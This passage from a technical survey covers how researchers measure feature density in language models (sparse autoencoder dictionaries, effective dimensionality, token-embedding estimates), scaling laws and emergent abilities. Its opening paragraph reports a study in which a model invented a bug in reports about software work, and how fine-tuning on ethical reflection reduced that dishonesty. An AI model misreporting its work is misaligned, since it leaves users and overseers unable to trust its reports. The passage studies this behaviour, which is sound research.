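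Fine-tuning can also connect existing concepts to new situations. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on its ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to. They tested it without interruptions, on reports about software work in which the model had earlier invented a bug. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more active in the J-space during these tasks. Removing 176 such directions raised the fine-tuned model's score to 0.22, but had no effect on the model before fine-tuning.

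Haiku presumably had a concept of honesty before this training, but the concept had little influence on its reports. The training gave the model no honest reports to copy, but it changed when the concept became active and what the concept affected. Whether the training revealed an ability or created one depends on whether "ability" means having the concept or using it in that situation.

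## Measuring density in trained models

In the toy networks described earlier, researchers chose the features themselves, so they could count how many the network stored. A trained language model comes with no list of its features. We may know its width, but density also depends on which features the model represents and how accurately a readout recovers them. Researchers have therefore looked for quantities they can measure without knowing the true features.

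### Counting the entries in a dictionary

The most direct approach is to let a sparse autoencoder learn a list of features, often called a dictionary, and count its entries. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this for the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model from Anthropic. Their autoencoder computes an activation fᵢ for each dictionary feature from the model's activation vector h, then rebuilds the vector from the feature directions wᵢ:

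fᵢ = ReLU(vᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ wᵢ

Training adjusts the readout weights vᵢ, the directions wᵢ and the constants bᵢ and c to minimise the average of

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ |wᵢ|

The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises activity, which pushes most of the fᵢ to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. The researchers trained dictionaries of three sizes and called a feature dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

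| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the rebuilt vectors explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals.

None of these totals is the number of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. The best dictionary size grew with computing power, so more computing power would have produced a longer list from the same model. The number of dead features also depends on the sample. A feature active once in 100 million tokens has about a 90% chance of looking dead in a sample of 10 million. Anthropic did not publish the model's size, so outsiders cannot work out the number of features per dimension.

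Whether a concept had its own feature depended strongly on how often the concept occurred. According to the 2026 version of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live (not dead) features. For the largest dictionary, that is roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features to have an even chance.

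We would expect this pattern if autoencoders learn common concepts first and concepts follow Zipf's law, under which the millionth most common concept is ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth. A dictionary ten times as long would then reach concepts ten times as rare, but the pattern does not show where the list of concepts would end. The autoencoder's training text was also very similar to Sonnet's, so it is unclear whether a concept's frequency in the autoencoder's text or in Sonnet's is what matters.

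A model can contain information that has no feature of its own in the dictionary extracted from it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but even the largest dictionary lacked features for some boroughs. The model may identify those boroughs through combinations of broader features.

### Why dictionary features may not be the model's features

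A longer dictionary can split a curve into pieces, as in the earlier example of counts, but it can also replace separate features with their combinations. Suppose a model uses 20 perpendicular directions for ten colours and ten shapes, and each input shows one coloured shape. With a dictionary of these 20 features, every input activates two features at strength 1, so the activity penalty is 2λ. With a dictionary of 100 combinations, such as "red square", every input activates one feature at strength 1.41, so the penalty is 1.41λ. Both dictionaries rebuild the vectors perfectly, so training favours the one with 100 entries even though the model has 20 features.

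Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that autoencoders trained from different starting values may give different feature counts for the same network.

A good reconstruction also does not show that the directions are right. A rough calculation shows how the autoencoders that Shi and colleagues cite could score well with almost random directions. For any vector in 4,096 dimensions, the 300 best-aligned of a million random directions each overlap with it by only about 0.06. In the sum of these 300 directions, the overlaps accumulate while the other components mostly cancel. With suitable scaling, the sum explains about half of the vector's squared length. A dictionary of random directions can therefore get fairly close to 65%, at least at this width.

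The evidence for individual features is better. Templeton and colleagues had a more capable model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When a feature was strongly active, the text almost always matched its description. The researchers chose these four because they were easy to interpret, so the result supports the claim that some dictionary features are meaningful but provides little evidence of how many are.

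### Effective features per neuron

Counting every entry equally gives a feature that is almost never active as much weight as a common one. Bereska and colleagues instead weight features by how much they are active. They run the autoencoder on many inputs and calculate each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation. The number of effective features is then

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The sum, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy of the shares. F equals the number of features if all are equally active and approaches 1 if a single feature dominates. For example, three features with total activations of 4, 1 and 1 have shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which gives F = 2.38. The researchers measure superposition by dividing F by the number of neurons. A value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than neurons.

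They interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. This cannot be literally true, because in the example three independent features would still need three perpendicular directions. The theorem behind the interpretation is about sending one symbol at a time, but a layer carries many features at once. F/m measures how widely activity spreads over the dictionary. It is not a density in the sense used here, because F does not require that a readout recover the features accurately.

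The researchers tested the measure by training 100 toy networks, with widely varying sparsity, that compressed 20 features into five neurons. The values obtained through an autoencoder had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated directly from each network's weights. The measure therefore ranks toy networks well, although a high correlation does not show that the absolute numbers are right.

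The researchers also tested small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, and found about 12 and 10 effective features respectively. When they compressed the reversal network from 45 dimensions to fewer, the ratio of features to dimensions rose from about 0.3 to 1. With further compression, performance fell and the ratio stopped rising. This fits the theory, because the features in these tasks are probably active on most inputs and so cannot share dimensions without interfering with each other too much.

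The result depends on the activity penalty, λ. On a task with known structure, the researchers varied the dictionary from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With a penalty of 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the dictionary grew, but with a penalty of 0.01 it kept rising. They attribute this continued rise to feature splitting. A very strong penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether. In a language model, we don't know the structure in advance, so it is harder to tell which penalty is right.

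For Pythia-70M, a small language model with a width of 512, the main text reports 5,600 effective features in one early MLP layer, or about 11 per dimension, out of 21,000 that were active at least once. A figure in the same paper shows a peak of 10,000 for this layer, or about 20 per dimension. Both ratios are well above 1, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on either.

Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare networks under identical settings. They did this to test a prediction that training networks to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors, would reduce superposition. On simple two-class image tasks, the number of effective features instead as much as doubled. On ten-class tasks, it fell by up to 60%. Wider networks were more likely to gain features, so the effect seems to depend on a network's spare capacity.

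### Estimates from token embeddings

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, estimates how many features a model has room for without using an autoencoder. The method has two steps:

1. Measure the cosine between every pair of token embeddings, the vectors with which tokens enter the residual stream. Take the mean plus two standard deviations as ε, the overlap that the model tolerates between unrelated directions.
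2. Estimate how many directions fit into m dimensions if no two overlap by more than ε.

For the second step, Guha used optimisation to spread out sets of up to 32,000 directions, then fitted a formula to the largest overlap in each set:

number of directions ≈ m × exp(mε²/1.293)

A more flexible version with four fitted constants matched the data slightly better, and Guha used it for the estimates below.

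| Model | Width, m | Tolerated overlap, ε | Estimated directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 40 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 6.4 million |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 8 quadrillion |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 44 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 120 billion |

The estimates are extremely sensitive to ε. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B have the same width, but their estimates differ by a factor of almost 200 million, and the older, weaker model has the higher one. The estimates are also sensitive to the choice of formula. For Llama 2 7B, the simpler formula gives 2.2 billion directions instead of 40 million, although both formulas predict the overlaps in the optimised sets with an average error below 10%. The results differ this much because both formulas extrapolate far beyond 32,000 directions.

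Guha calls the threshold a heuristic and the absolute values unreliable. The formula also requires every pair to overlap by less than ε, and the embeddings do not meet this condition. If their cosines follow a bell curve, about 2% of pairs exceed the threshold, or roughly 12 million pairs for a vocabulary of 32,000. Guha concludes that training packs directions much more efficiently than chance. But the cosines between random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1/64, so the same rule would give them an ε of only 0.031, less than half the value for Llama 2 7B.

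As with the embeddings for document search, Guha's fitted curve shows what one optimisation method achieved, not the upper bound that Guha takes it to be. A known construction, called mutually unbiased bases, gives 8.4 million directions in 4,096 dimensions with no overlap above 1/64, while Guha's four-constant formula allows only about 9,500 at that overlap.

The method also assumes that features can overlap as much as token embeddings do, which Guha has not tested. In many smaller models, the embeddings are not close to perpendicular (ε is above 0.2), and the formula gives meaningless results. Most of these models use the same vectors to read tokens in and to score the next token, which may explain the difference. These models could still store features along nearly perpendicular directions in later layers.

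### Effective dimensionality

Unlike the number of features, effective dimensionality can be calculated directly from activations. Suppose the activations vary along three perpendicular axes, with variances of 4, 1 and 1. The participation ratio is

(4 + 1 + 1)² / (4² + 1² + 1²) = 36/18 = 2

so the activations vary about as widely as if they were spread equally over two dimensions. Other measures give different answers for the same data. Effective rank applies the entropy formula for F to the shares of variance, and gives 2.38. Counting the axes needed to explain 99% of the variance gives 3. Comparing figures between papers therefore requires checking which measure each one used.

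All three are linear measures, based on variance along straight axes. Intrinsic dimension instead asks how many coordinates it takes to specify a point on the surface where the activations lie. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but needs two axes. One common estimator, TwoNN, compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points lie on a surface of dimension D and are evenly spread locally, the share of points whose second neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the first is

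μ^(−D)

This ratio exceeds 2 for half of the points on a line, but for only about one point in 1,000 on a ten-dimensional surface. The estimator finds the dimension D that best matches the observed ratios.

The number of axes needed for 99% of the variance and the intrinsic dimension respond differently to model size. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) measured both in Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, using 17-word sentences from an artificial grammar with 12 independent word choices. The main measurements were repeated on ordinary text. The number of axes grew in proportion to model width, reaching the thousands, while intrinsic dimension stayed in the tens.

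Wider models therefore spread their activations over more axes without needing many more coordinates to describe them. This may be useful, since a linear readout can make more distinctions when a surface bends through more dimensions, as with the curve of counts. But the extra axes don't show that a wider model represents more features of these sentences.

Shuffling the words in each sentence lowered intrinsic dimension and raised linear dimension in the trained models. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues suggest that intrinsic dimension reflects the meaning of a sentence and linear dimension its surface form. In most of the models, linear dimension also correlated closely with how well a standard compression program could shrink the text, while intrinsic dimension did not.

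### Expansion and compression during training

Effective dimensionality can both rise and fall as a model learns. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured it as the effective rank of final-layer activations at many points during the training of Pythia and OLMo-2 models. Effective rank first collapsed, then grew two- to threefold, and later fell again. OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further expansion late in training. Prediction error fell almost steadily throughout, so these reversals were not visible in it.

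Performance improved during both expansion and compression, but the timing depended on the task. As effective rank grew, the Pythia models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short phrases in their training text. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, rose in both phases. On TriviaQA, which requires the model to produce a fact, most of the improvement came during compression.

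Over the whole of training, SciQ accuracy and effective rank were negatively correlated in all six models tested, with coefficients between −0.62 and −0.89. This is weak evidence that compression improves performance, because accuracy generally rises with training and so will correlate negatively with anything that falls for most of that time. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

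They also tested the activations more directly by removing some of the axes. The table gives accuracy on SciQ, where guessing among the four answers would give 25%.

| Activations | Pythia 1B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 83.8% | 97.0% |
| Without the ten axes of greatest variance | 84.9% | 96.6% |
| With only those ten axes | 22.5% | 15.5% |
| With only the top 50 axes | 31.8% | 30.8% |

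The axes with the most variance dominate the participation ratio but were almost irrelevant to the answers. The comparison is uneven because removing ten axes leaves thousands in place. Still, it shows that a model can depend on information in directions that contribute little to effective dimensionality, so a low value does not mean that the model represents few useful features.

To explain the phases, Li and colleagues analysed a simple linear classifier. It reproduced all three phases only if some classes were more common than others and there were fewer dimensions than classes. The model learns the common classes first, which spreads out its activations. By the time it starts to separate the rarer ones, it has no unused dimensions left, so it mostly reuses the strongest existing axes and effective rank falls. In this model, compression is a sign that more classes are sharing the same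 dimensions, but we would infer the opposite if we treated effective rank as a measure of density.

Later training changes effective rank too. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B, it rose during training on example answers and on human preferences between answers, but fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. After the reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition maths problems within 16 attempts but fewer within 256. The fall in effective rank therefore accompanied more reliable but less varied answers.

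Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension in the Pythia models fell sharply early in training, before about step 1,000, roughly when scores on language tasks began to improve. They see this as a sign of emerging linguistic ability. However, Li and colleagues found that the initial collapse in effective rank happens while developers are gradually raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. The timing of these changes may therefore partly reflect the training schedule.

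### Bits stored in the weights

Weights and activations have separate capacities. The weights hold what the model has learned from all its training text, while an activation vector holds only what the model represents at one token of one input. The two capacities also grow at different rates, because doubling a network's width doubles the length of its activation vectors but roughly quadruples the number of weights.

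In a later part of their series, published in 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li estimated how much information a model's weights can store. They trained models on invented facts, so they knew exactly how much information the training text contained. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, compared with about 1 bit for models trained on each fact 100 times.

*How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) used random sequences of tokens instead. These contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them, and the improvement in bits measures how much it has stored. As the training data grew, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised this capacity by less than 10%. The two estimates come from different kinds of data, so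 they do not necessarily conflict.

At these rates, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 to 25 billion bits, while an activation vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits. Neither figure is a count of features, because a stored fact may take many bits and, as the experiments with single biographies showed, a model may be unable to use that fact to answer questions.

These estimates affect how much a layer might compute. The width of about 1,100 given earlier for computing a million arbitrary conjunctions assumes that training can use all 16 bits of every weight. At 3.6 bits per weight, the required width is about 2,300, and at 2 bits it is about 3,000. Both of these widths assume that training can use weights as efficiently for computing conjunctions as for memorising text.

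## How density and prediction error change with width

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts. For a language model, it is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39. Loss follows a power law if it has the form c/m^α + L₀, where m is the width (or another measure of size) and c, α and L₀ are constants. Each doubling of m then divides the first term by 2^α, which halves it if α is 1 but lowers it by only 7% if α is 0.1. L₀ remains at any size, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty.

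Power laws describe the loss of language models well over a wide range of sizes, but researchers disagree about the cause. One proposed cause is interference between features that share dimensions. This proposal is based on toy models, in which the loss is the squared error in recovering the features' values.

### From some features to all of them

In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) used the compression network of Elhage and colleagues, but made every feature equally important and, at first, equally common. In their main example, each of 10,000 features had a 0.5% chance of being active, so a typical input had about 50 active features, each with a value between 0 and 2. They trained networks of many widths and measured the length of the vector representing each feature.

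In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, although nothing in the data distinguished one group from the other. Features in one group had directions of similar, substantial length, while those in the other had directions of almost zero length, so the network ignored them. Wider networks ignored fewer features, and beyond a critical width every feature had a direction of similar length.

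The critical width depends on two costs. If the network ignores a feature, it loses that feature's whole variance, however wide the layer is. If it represents the feature, it adds interference, which grows with the number of active features, k, and shrinks with m. Guo and colleagues found that the two costs are comparable when the width is of order

k ln(d/k)

In the example, this is 50 × ln 200, or about 265. The true critical width is this figure times a constant that depends on how much the active values vary, so 265 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. When the researchers changed k, the transition moved as the formula predicts.

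The width that basis pursuit needs grows at the same rate. Garg and colleagues' nearly quadratic bound also applies to the kind of readout the toy network uses, but it covers the worst combination of features, whereas training minimises the average error.

The change that Guo and colleagues call a phase transition is continuous. The share of features with a direction rises smoothly to 100%, and the loss curve bends at the critical width without dropping suddenly. The bend is perfectly sharp only in the limit of very large numbers of features, dimensions and active features.

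Superposition also starts well below the critical width, and represented features outnumbered dimensions at every width in the experiment. To see why, suppose a network has already given each dimension to one feature and now adds another feature opposite an existing one, as in the code [1, −1]. In the example, this removes an error of about 0.0067, which is the new feature's variance. It adds error only when both features are active, and that added error averages about 0.00003, roughly 200 times less than the error removed.

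The number of represented features per dimension peaks around the critical width. If that width were exactly 265, the peak would be about 38. Further widening gives the same 10,000 features more room, so the ratio falls while the readings improve. For networks much wider than the critical width, the total loss is approximately

(2σ²k²/m) ln(d/k)

where σ² is the variance of the active values, here 1/3. Interference on each reading has a variance proportional to k/m. To keep thousands of inactive features from giving false readings, the network needs a bias well above this noise, which contributes the logarithm. The bias then lowers the readings of all k active features, which contributes the second factor of k.

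At a width of 2,650, this formula leaves about 5% of each feature's variance unexplained. If we require 95% accuracy, the density is therefore roughly four features per dimension, far below the peak of 38. The peak figure includes all features that have a direction, but many of them are hard to read at that width.

When some features are more common than others, the network represents the common ones first and gives them more space. Uneven frequencies raise the critical width, because the rarest features are represented only at larger widths, but they also lower the loss. These results come from a toy model with mostly independent features. Guo and colleagues cite a related finding in language models by Sarkar and Deka, who trained narrow models to imitate a larger one. The narrow models stopped improving at a loss that reflected the features they had dropped.

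### Two ways for loss to depend on width

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*) had earlier compared the two kinds of representation on the same data. They trained similar networks on up to 10,240 features of unequal frequency, with one active on average. They controlled how many features a network represented by adjusting weight decay, a training rule that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. With ordinary weight decay, the networks dropped the rarer features. When they replaced it with a rule that pushed each direction towards a length of one, the networks represented every feature.

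Suppose a network represents the r most common features perfectly and reads the rest as zero. It then makes an error only when one of the missing features is active. If pᵢ is the frequency of the i-th most common feature, the expected loss is

(4/3) × Σ pᵢ, with i running over the missing features

The factor 4/3 is the average square of an active value between 0 and 2. The loss is therefore proportional to the total frequency of the missing features, and how it changes with width depends on the feature frequencies in the data. If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i^1.2 and the list of features is very long, the total frequency of features beyond the first r falls as 1/r^0.2, so doubling the number of represented features lowers the loss by only 13%. If frequencies fall exponentially down the list, the loss does not follow a power law. The simulations matched the formula closely.

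If the network represents all the features, the loss comes from their overlaps. When only feature j is active, with value v, the reading for feature i before the bias and the ReLU is v(wᵢ · wⱼ). It should be zero, so the squared error is v²(wᵢ · wⱼ)². We can find the typical size of this overlap by pointing the first axis along wⱼ, which makes the first coordinate of wᵢ equal to wᵢ · wⱼ. The m squared coordinates of wᵢ add up to 1, because wᵢ has length one. If the directions spread evenly over the space, no axis is favoured, so each squared coordinate averages 1/m, including the squared overlap (wᵢ · wⱼ)².

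Doubling the width halves the average squared overlap, and by the Welch bound, no other arrangement of that many directions does much better. The bias and the ReLU remove much of the interference, but according to Liu, Liu and Gore, they change only the size of the loss, not its exponent. In simulations, the exponent stayed close to 1 whether the frequencies fell exponentially, as a power law or linearly.

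The loss fell faster, however, when feature frequencies dropped off steeply. When pᵢ was proportional to 1/i^α with α above about 1.5, the loss fell as 1/m^(2(α−1)), which is 1/m² for α = 2. Only about m²/2 directions can keep their overlaps as small as 1/√m, so the rarest features overlap more. The total frequency of the features beyond the first m²/2 falls at the same rate as the loss.

The researchers inferred this rule from their simulations and could not derive the point at which the exponent changes. The rule is surprising because, at large widths, a sum of two power laws normally follows the one that falls more slowly. Unless training keeps suppressing that slower term, the exponent could return to 1 at widths beyond the 10 to 100 dimensions tested. Tokens in natural language have an α of about 1, so the model predicts an exponent of 1 for them.

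The two papers differ on how the loss depends on k, the number of active features. Liu, Liu and Gore found that it grew roughly in proportion to k, while Guo and colleagues found nearly quadratic growth once all features have directions. Their experiments cover different ranges of k. At most seven or eight features were active on average in Liu, Liu and Gore's experiments, while Guo and colleagues' formula assumes that many are active at once.

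### The test on language models

Liu, Liu and Gore then looked for the same pattern in four open model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) whose models have about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each vocabulary token as a feature and its row of final scoring weights as that feature's direction. After they scaled all rows to length one, the average squared overlap between rows was roughly 1/m.

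They also measured the models' losses on four collections of text and fitted

loss = c/m^α + a remainder

with the same c and α for all models and a separate remainder for each combination of family and collection. The exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width lowers the first part by about 47%. This is close to the predicted 1, though about two error margins below it. A similar estimate for the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained in 2022 to study scaling, gave 0.88 ± 0.06.

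The interference account predicts an exponent near 1, but observing one is only moderate evidence that interference is the cause. The overlaps and the losses are separate measurements that could both fall as 1/m for different reasons. Any large set of directions spread evenly over the space has an average squared overlap of 1/m, whether or not the overlaps harm the predictions.

The test also covers only the output layer. It is convenient to use a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens as the list of features, but this leaves out everything the middle layers represent, such as the "Texas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support a particular interpretation of the output weights but do not identify the mechanism behind loss scaling throughout the network.

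Godey and colleagues found a threshold of about 1,000 dimensions for the softmax bottleneck, which is a reason to doubt that the output layer is the main limit in wide models. It could still be the main limit, because a gradual 1/m effect might have been too small to notice above that threshold.

Depth also complicates the fit, because larger models in these families usually have more layers as well as wider ones. A fit that includes only width therefore attributes the benefit of the extra layers to width. Liu, Liu and Gore acknowledged this, but argued that the total loss could still appear to scale as 1/m if the depth-related part fell at a similar rate.

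### The dimension of the data

An older account, Sharma and Kaplan's *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (2022), explains scaling without superposition. It assumes that a network maps its inputs to points on a surface, or manifold, of intrinsic dimension D. A larger network divides this surface into smaller regions and fits a simple function in each.

Suppose the regions have side length s. Covering the surface takes a number of regions proportional to 1/s^D, and the number of parameters, N, grows in proportion. A ReLU network can fit a flat, sloping piece in each region, which leaves an error proportional to s² if the true function is smooth. The squared error is then proportional to s⁴, so the loss falls as

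1/N^(4/D)

Halving the side length lowers the loss by a factor of 16 but takes 2^D times as many parameters, or 4,096 times as many when D = 12. The exponent depends only on the data, so two architectures should have the same exponent even if one has a lower loss at every size.

To test the prediction, Sharma and Kaplan estimated D from the last hidden layer with a method similar to TwoNN, and separately measured the exponent by training networks of different sizes. The prediction held for small networks trained to imitate random "teacher" networks, a setup in which they could vary the dimension. They also tested it on image classifiers. For GPT-type language models, they could give only a lower bound on D, because the estimates become very uncertain in high dimensions.

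The account therefore makes no sharp prediction for language yet. Sharma and Kaplan used an exponent of 0.076 from early work on language models, which implies a dimension of about 53. The later Chinchilla study found an exponent of 0.34, which implies a dimension of about 12. Yizhou Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* attributes the difference partly to the assumption in the early fits that L₀ was zero. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimensions in Pythia were in the tens, which is too imprecise to decide between 12 and 53.

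Other theories also derive the exponent from the data. In some of them, models learn skills or facts in discrete units, starting with the most common. These theories make predictions similar to those of the toy model in which a network ignores its rarer features and its loss depends on how often those features occur.

### Width, depth and training time

Exponents for the number of parameters N and the width m are hard to compare because N also depends on depth. A transformer with ℓ layers has roughly 12m²ℓ parameters. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives width, depth and the amount of training data separate terms in its formula for the loss. Fitting the formula to about 200 results from the Chinchilla models gave exponents of 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The formula differed from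 the actual losses by 0.4% on average.

The width exponent is stronger evidence than the earlier 0.91 because the new fit separates width from depth. But the researchers proposed the sum of separate terms without deriving it, and a formula with seven adjustable numbers can fit well without describing the causes.

*Inverse Depth Scaling* explains the depth term by averaging. If ℓ layers each make a similar estimate with independent errors, the squared error of the average falls as 1/ℓ. If the layers instead traced a smooth path in small steps, the loss should fall as 1/ℓ³ once training is complete. In Pythia-410M, the middle layers changed the activation vector by similar small amounts for 99.6% of tokens, and successive changes pointed in nearly unrelated directions. This fits averaging better than a smooth path. The paper does not explain why the layers would become so similar. *Emergent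 Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) tries to explain this by studying nonlinear attention.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that layers form groups, with each group serving a different function and averaging happening within each group. This could explain how most layers do similar work even though two-step recall needs different layers for different steps. In Pythia-12B, they found one group that retrieved information about the Space Needle and a later group that extracted "Seattle" from it. The loss is also an average over all tokens, and few of these may need several steps of recall.

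Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine these results into a general claim, that the exponents are the same for a wide range of data and architectures and only the coefficients change. They replace the amount of data with training time τ, which adds up the sizes of all the training updates:

loss = a/m + b/ℓ + c/τ^(1/3) + L₀

The exponent of 1/3 comes from the softmax function. As a model's next-token predictions become more confident, the training signal weakens, which slows further progress.

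With a fixed number of parameters, the best shape makes the width term twice as large as the depth term. If developers also divide a fixed amount of computation optimally between model size and training, the formula predicts the following shares of the reducible loss, the part above L₀:

| Term | Proposed cause | Share of reducible loss | Fall in reducible loss if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | Overlap between features | 1/3 | 17% |
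| Depth | Averaging over similar layers | 1/6 | 8% |
| Training time | Weakening training signal | 1/2 | 10% |

Even if this account is right, interference between features causes only a third of the reducible loss in such a model. Doubling only the width would halve the loss from interference but roughly quadruple the number of parameters.

The formula also explains why the exponent measured for the number of parameters, N, in the Chinchilla study is 0.34, close to 1/3. At the best shape, width and depth both grow in proportion to N^(1/3), so both terms fall as 1/N^(1/3). The manifold account fits the same value if the data have about 12 dimensions, so the measurement does not show which account is right.

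Existing model families provide limited evidence for splitting the loss into width and depth terms. Liu and Gore fitted the two terms for Pythia to only six models, and call this evidence less conclusive. In the Farseer family, width is exactly proportional to depth, so no fit can separate their effects. Most developers choose similar shapes, and the formula predicts that width-to-depth ratios from about 20 to 180 raise the reducible loss by less than 5%. Models outside this range would be the most useful for testing the split, but few developers have a reason to train them.

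Models with the same loss may also have different abilities. Liu suggests that a wider one could be better at tasks that need knowledge and a deeper one at tasks that need reasoning. This would fit the limits on width and depth described in earlier sections, but he offers it only as a possibility.

### Measurements that would tell the accounts apart

An informative experiment would train two models with very unusual shapes. Each would have 64 times as many parameters as a model with the best shape, with all the extra parameters in width for one and in depth for the other, and enough training to make the training term negligible. In the wider model, m would be eight times as large, and Liu and Gore's formula predicts that about 42% of the size-related loss would remain. The deeper model would retain 67% because its width term would not change. If only the number of parameters mattered, with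 an exponent of 1/3, 25% would remain in both. Differences this large should be visible even if the formula is only roughly right.

Researchers could test the accounts more directly by training models on artificial languages whose intrinsic dimension they control. Doubling the dimension should halve the exponent if the manifold account is right, whereas under the interference account the width exponent should stay near 1 unless the frequencies are very steep, and only the coefficient should change. The experiment would need a fixed depth and long training so that the other terms do not obscure the result.

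The exponent also depends on when in training it is measured. Liu and Gore cite a theory based on the statistics of language that predicts an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 for the amount of data. This matches the exponent early in training, but later the exponent is closer to 1/3. They suggest that the data determine the exponent early on, when predictions are still spread over many tokens, and that the softmax function determines it once predictions become confident. A fit that mixes early and late results could therefore produce an exponent that neither explanation predicts.

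To show that overlaps cause the loss, researchers would have to change the overlaps while keeping the width and the data fixed, and check whether the loss changes by the predicted amount. Changing the shape or the data would not show this. Liu, Liu and Gore point to nGPT, an architecture that keeps its vectors at length one and trains faster, as a possible example of changing the overlaps. But nGPT changes much more than the overlaps, so its success is weak evidence. A better test would also include the middle layers, where researchers would first need a reliable way to find the features.

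## Why abilities can appear suddenly with scale

The average loss of language models falls smoothly as they grow, but scores on particular tasks can stay near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rise steeply. One possible reason is that larger models have room for features that smaller ones leave out. If so, measuring representational density might help predict what the next model can do. However, several other mechanisms also produce steep rises, some of them even in networks of fixed width.

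### The claim of 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They thought nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. They gathered published results for several model families and plotted the scores against the computation used to train each model.

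Many of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt gives a few solved examples before the question. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models scored at chance. GPT-3's developers had suggested its architecture as a possible reason, but PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without a major change in architecture.

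The model size at which an ability appears can vary. Gopher rose clearly above chance on MMLU at 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla at 70 billion, although the two models took about the same amount of computation to train. Wei and colleagues also expected better training data to reduce this size.

Large gaps between the tested model sizes can make an ability seem to appear more suddenly than it does. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites accuracies on three-digit addition of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The largest model is about 13 times the size of the second largest, and these figures include no models in between.

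### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps in ability come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a task takes ten steps, each step succeeds independently with the same probability, and an answer counts only if every step is right. Raising the success rate per step from 80% to 95% then raises the share of correct answers from about 11% to 60%.

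| Chance of getting one step right | Loss per step | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

A researcher who gave marks for each step would see scores of 50%, 90% and 99%. One who marked only the final answer would see almost nothing at first and then a large gain. In general, if an answer has L tokens, then

accuracy ≈ exp(−L × loss per token)

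so a smooth fall in loss can produce a steep rise in accuracy, especially for long answers.

Multiple-choice scoring adds a threshold. The model gets full marks if it gives the right option a higher probability than any other. If the right option has 24% and the most likely wrong option has 26%, shifting just over one percentage point from the wrong option to the right one changes the mark from 0 to 1.

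Small tests can hide early progress. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that averaging can hide progress too, because the combined score on easy and hard questions may show a threshold even when the score on each group improves more smoothly.

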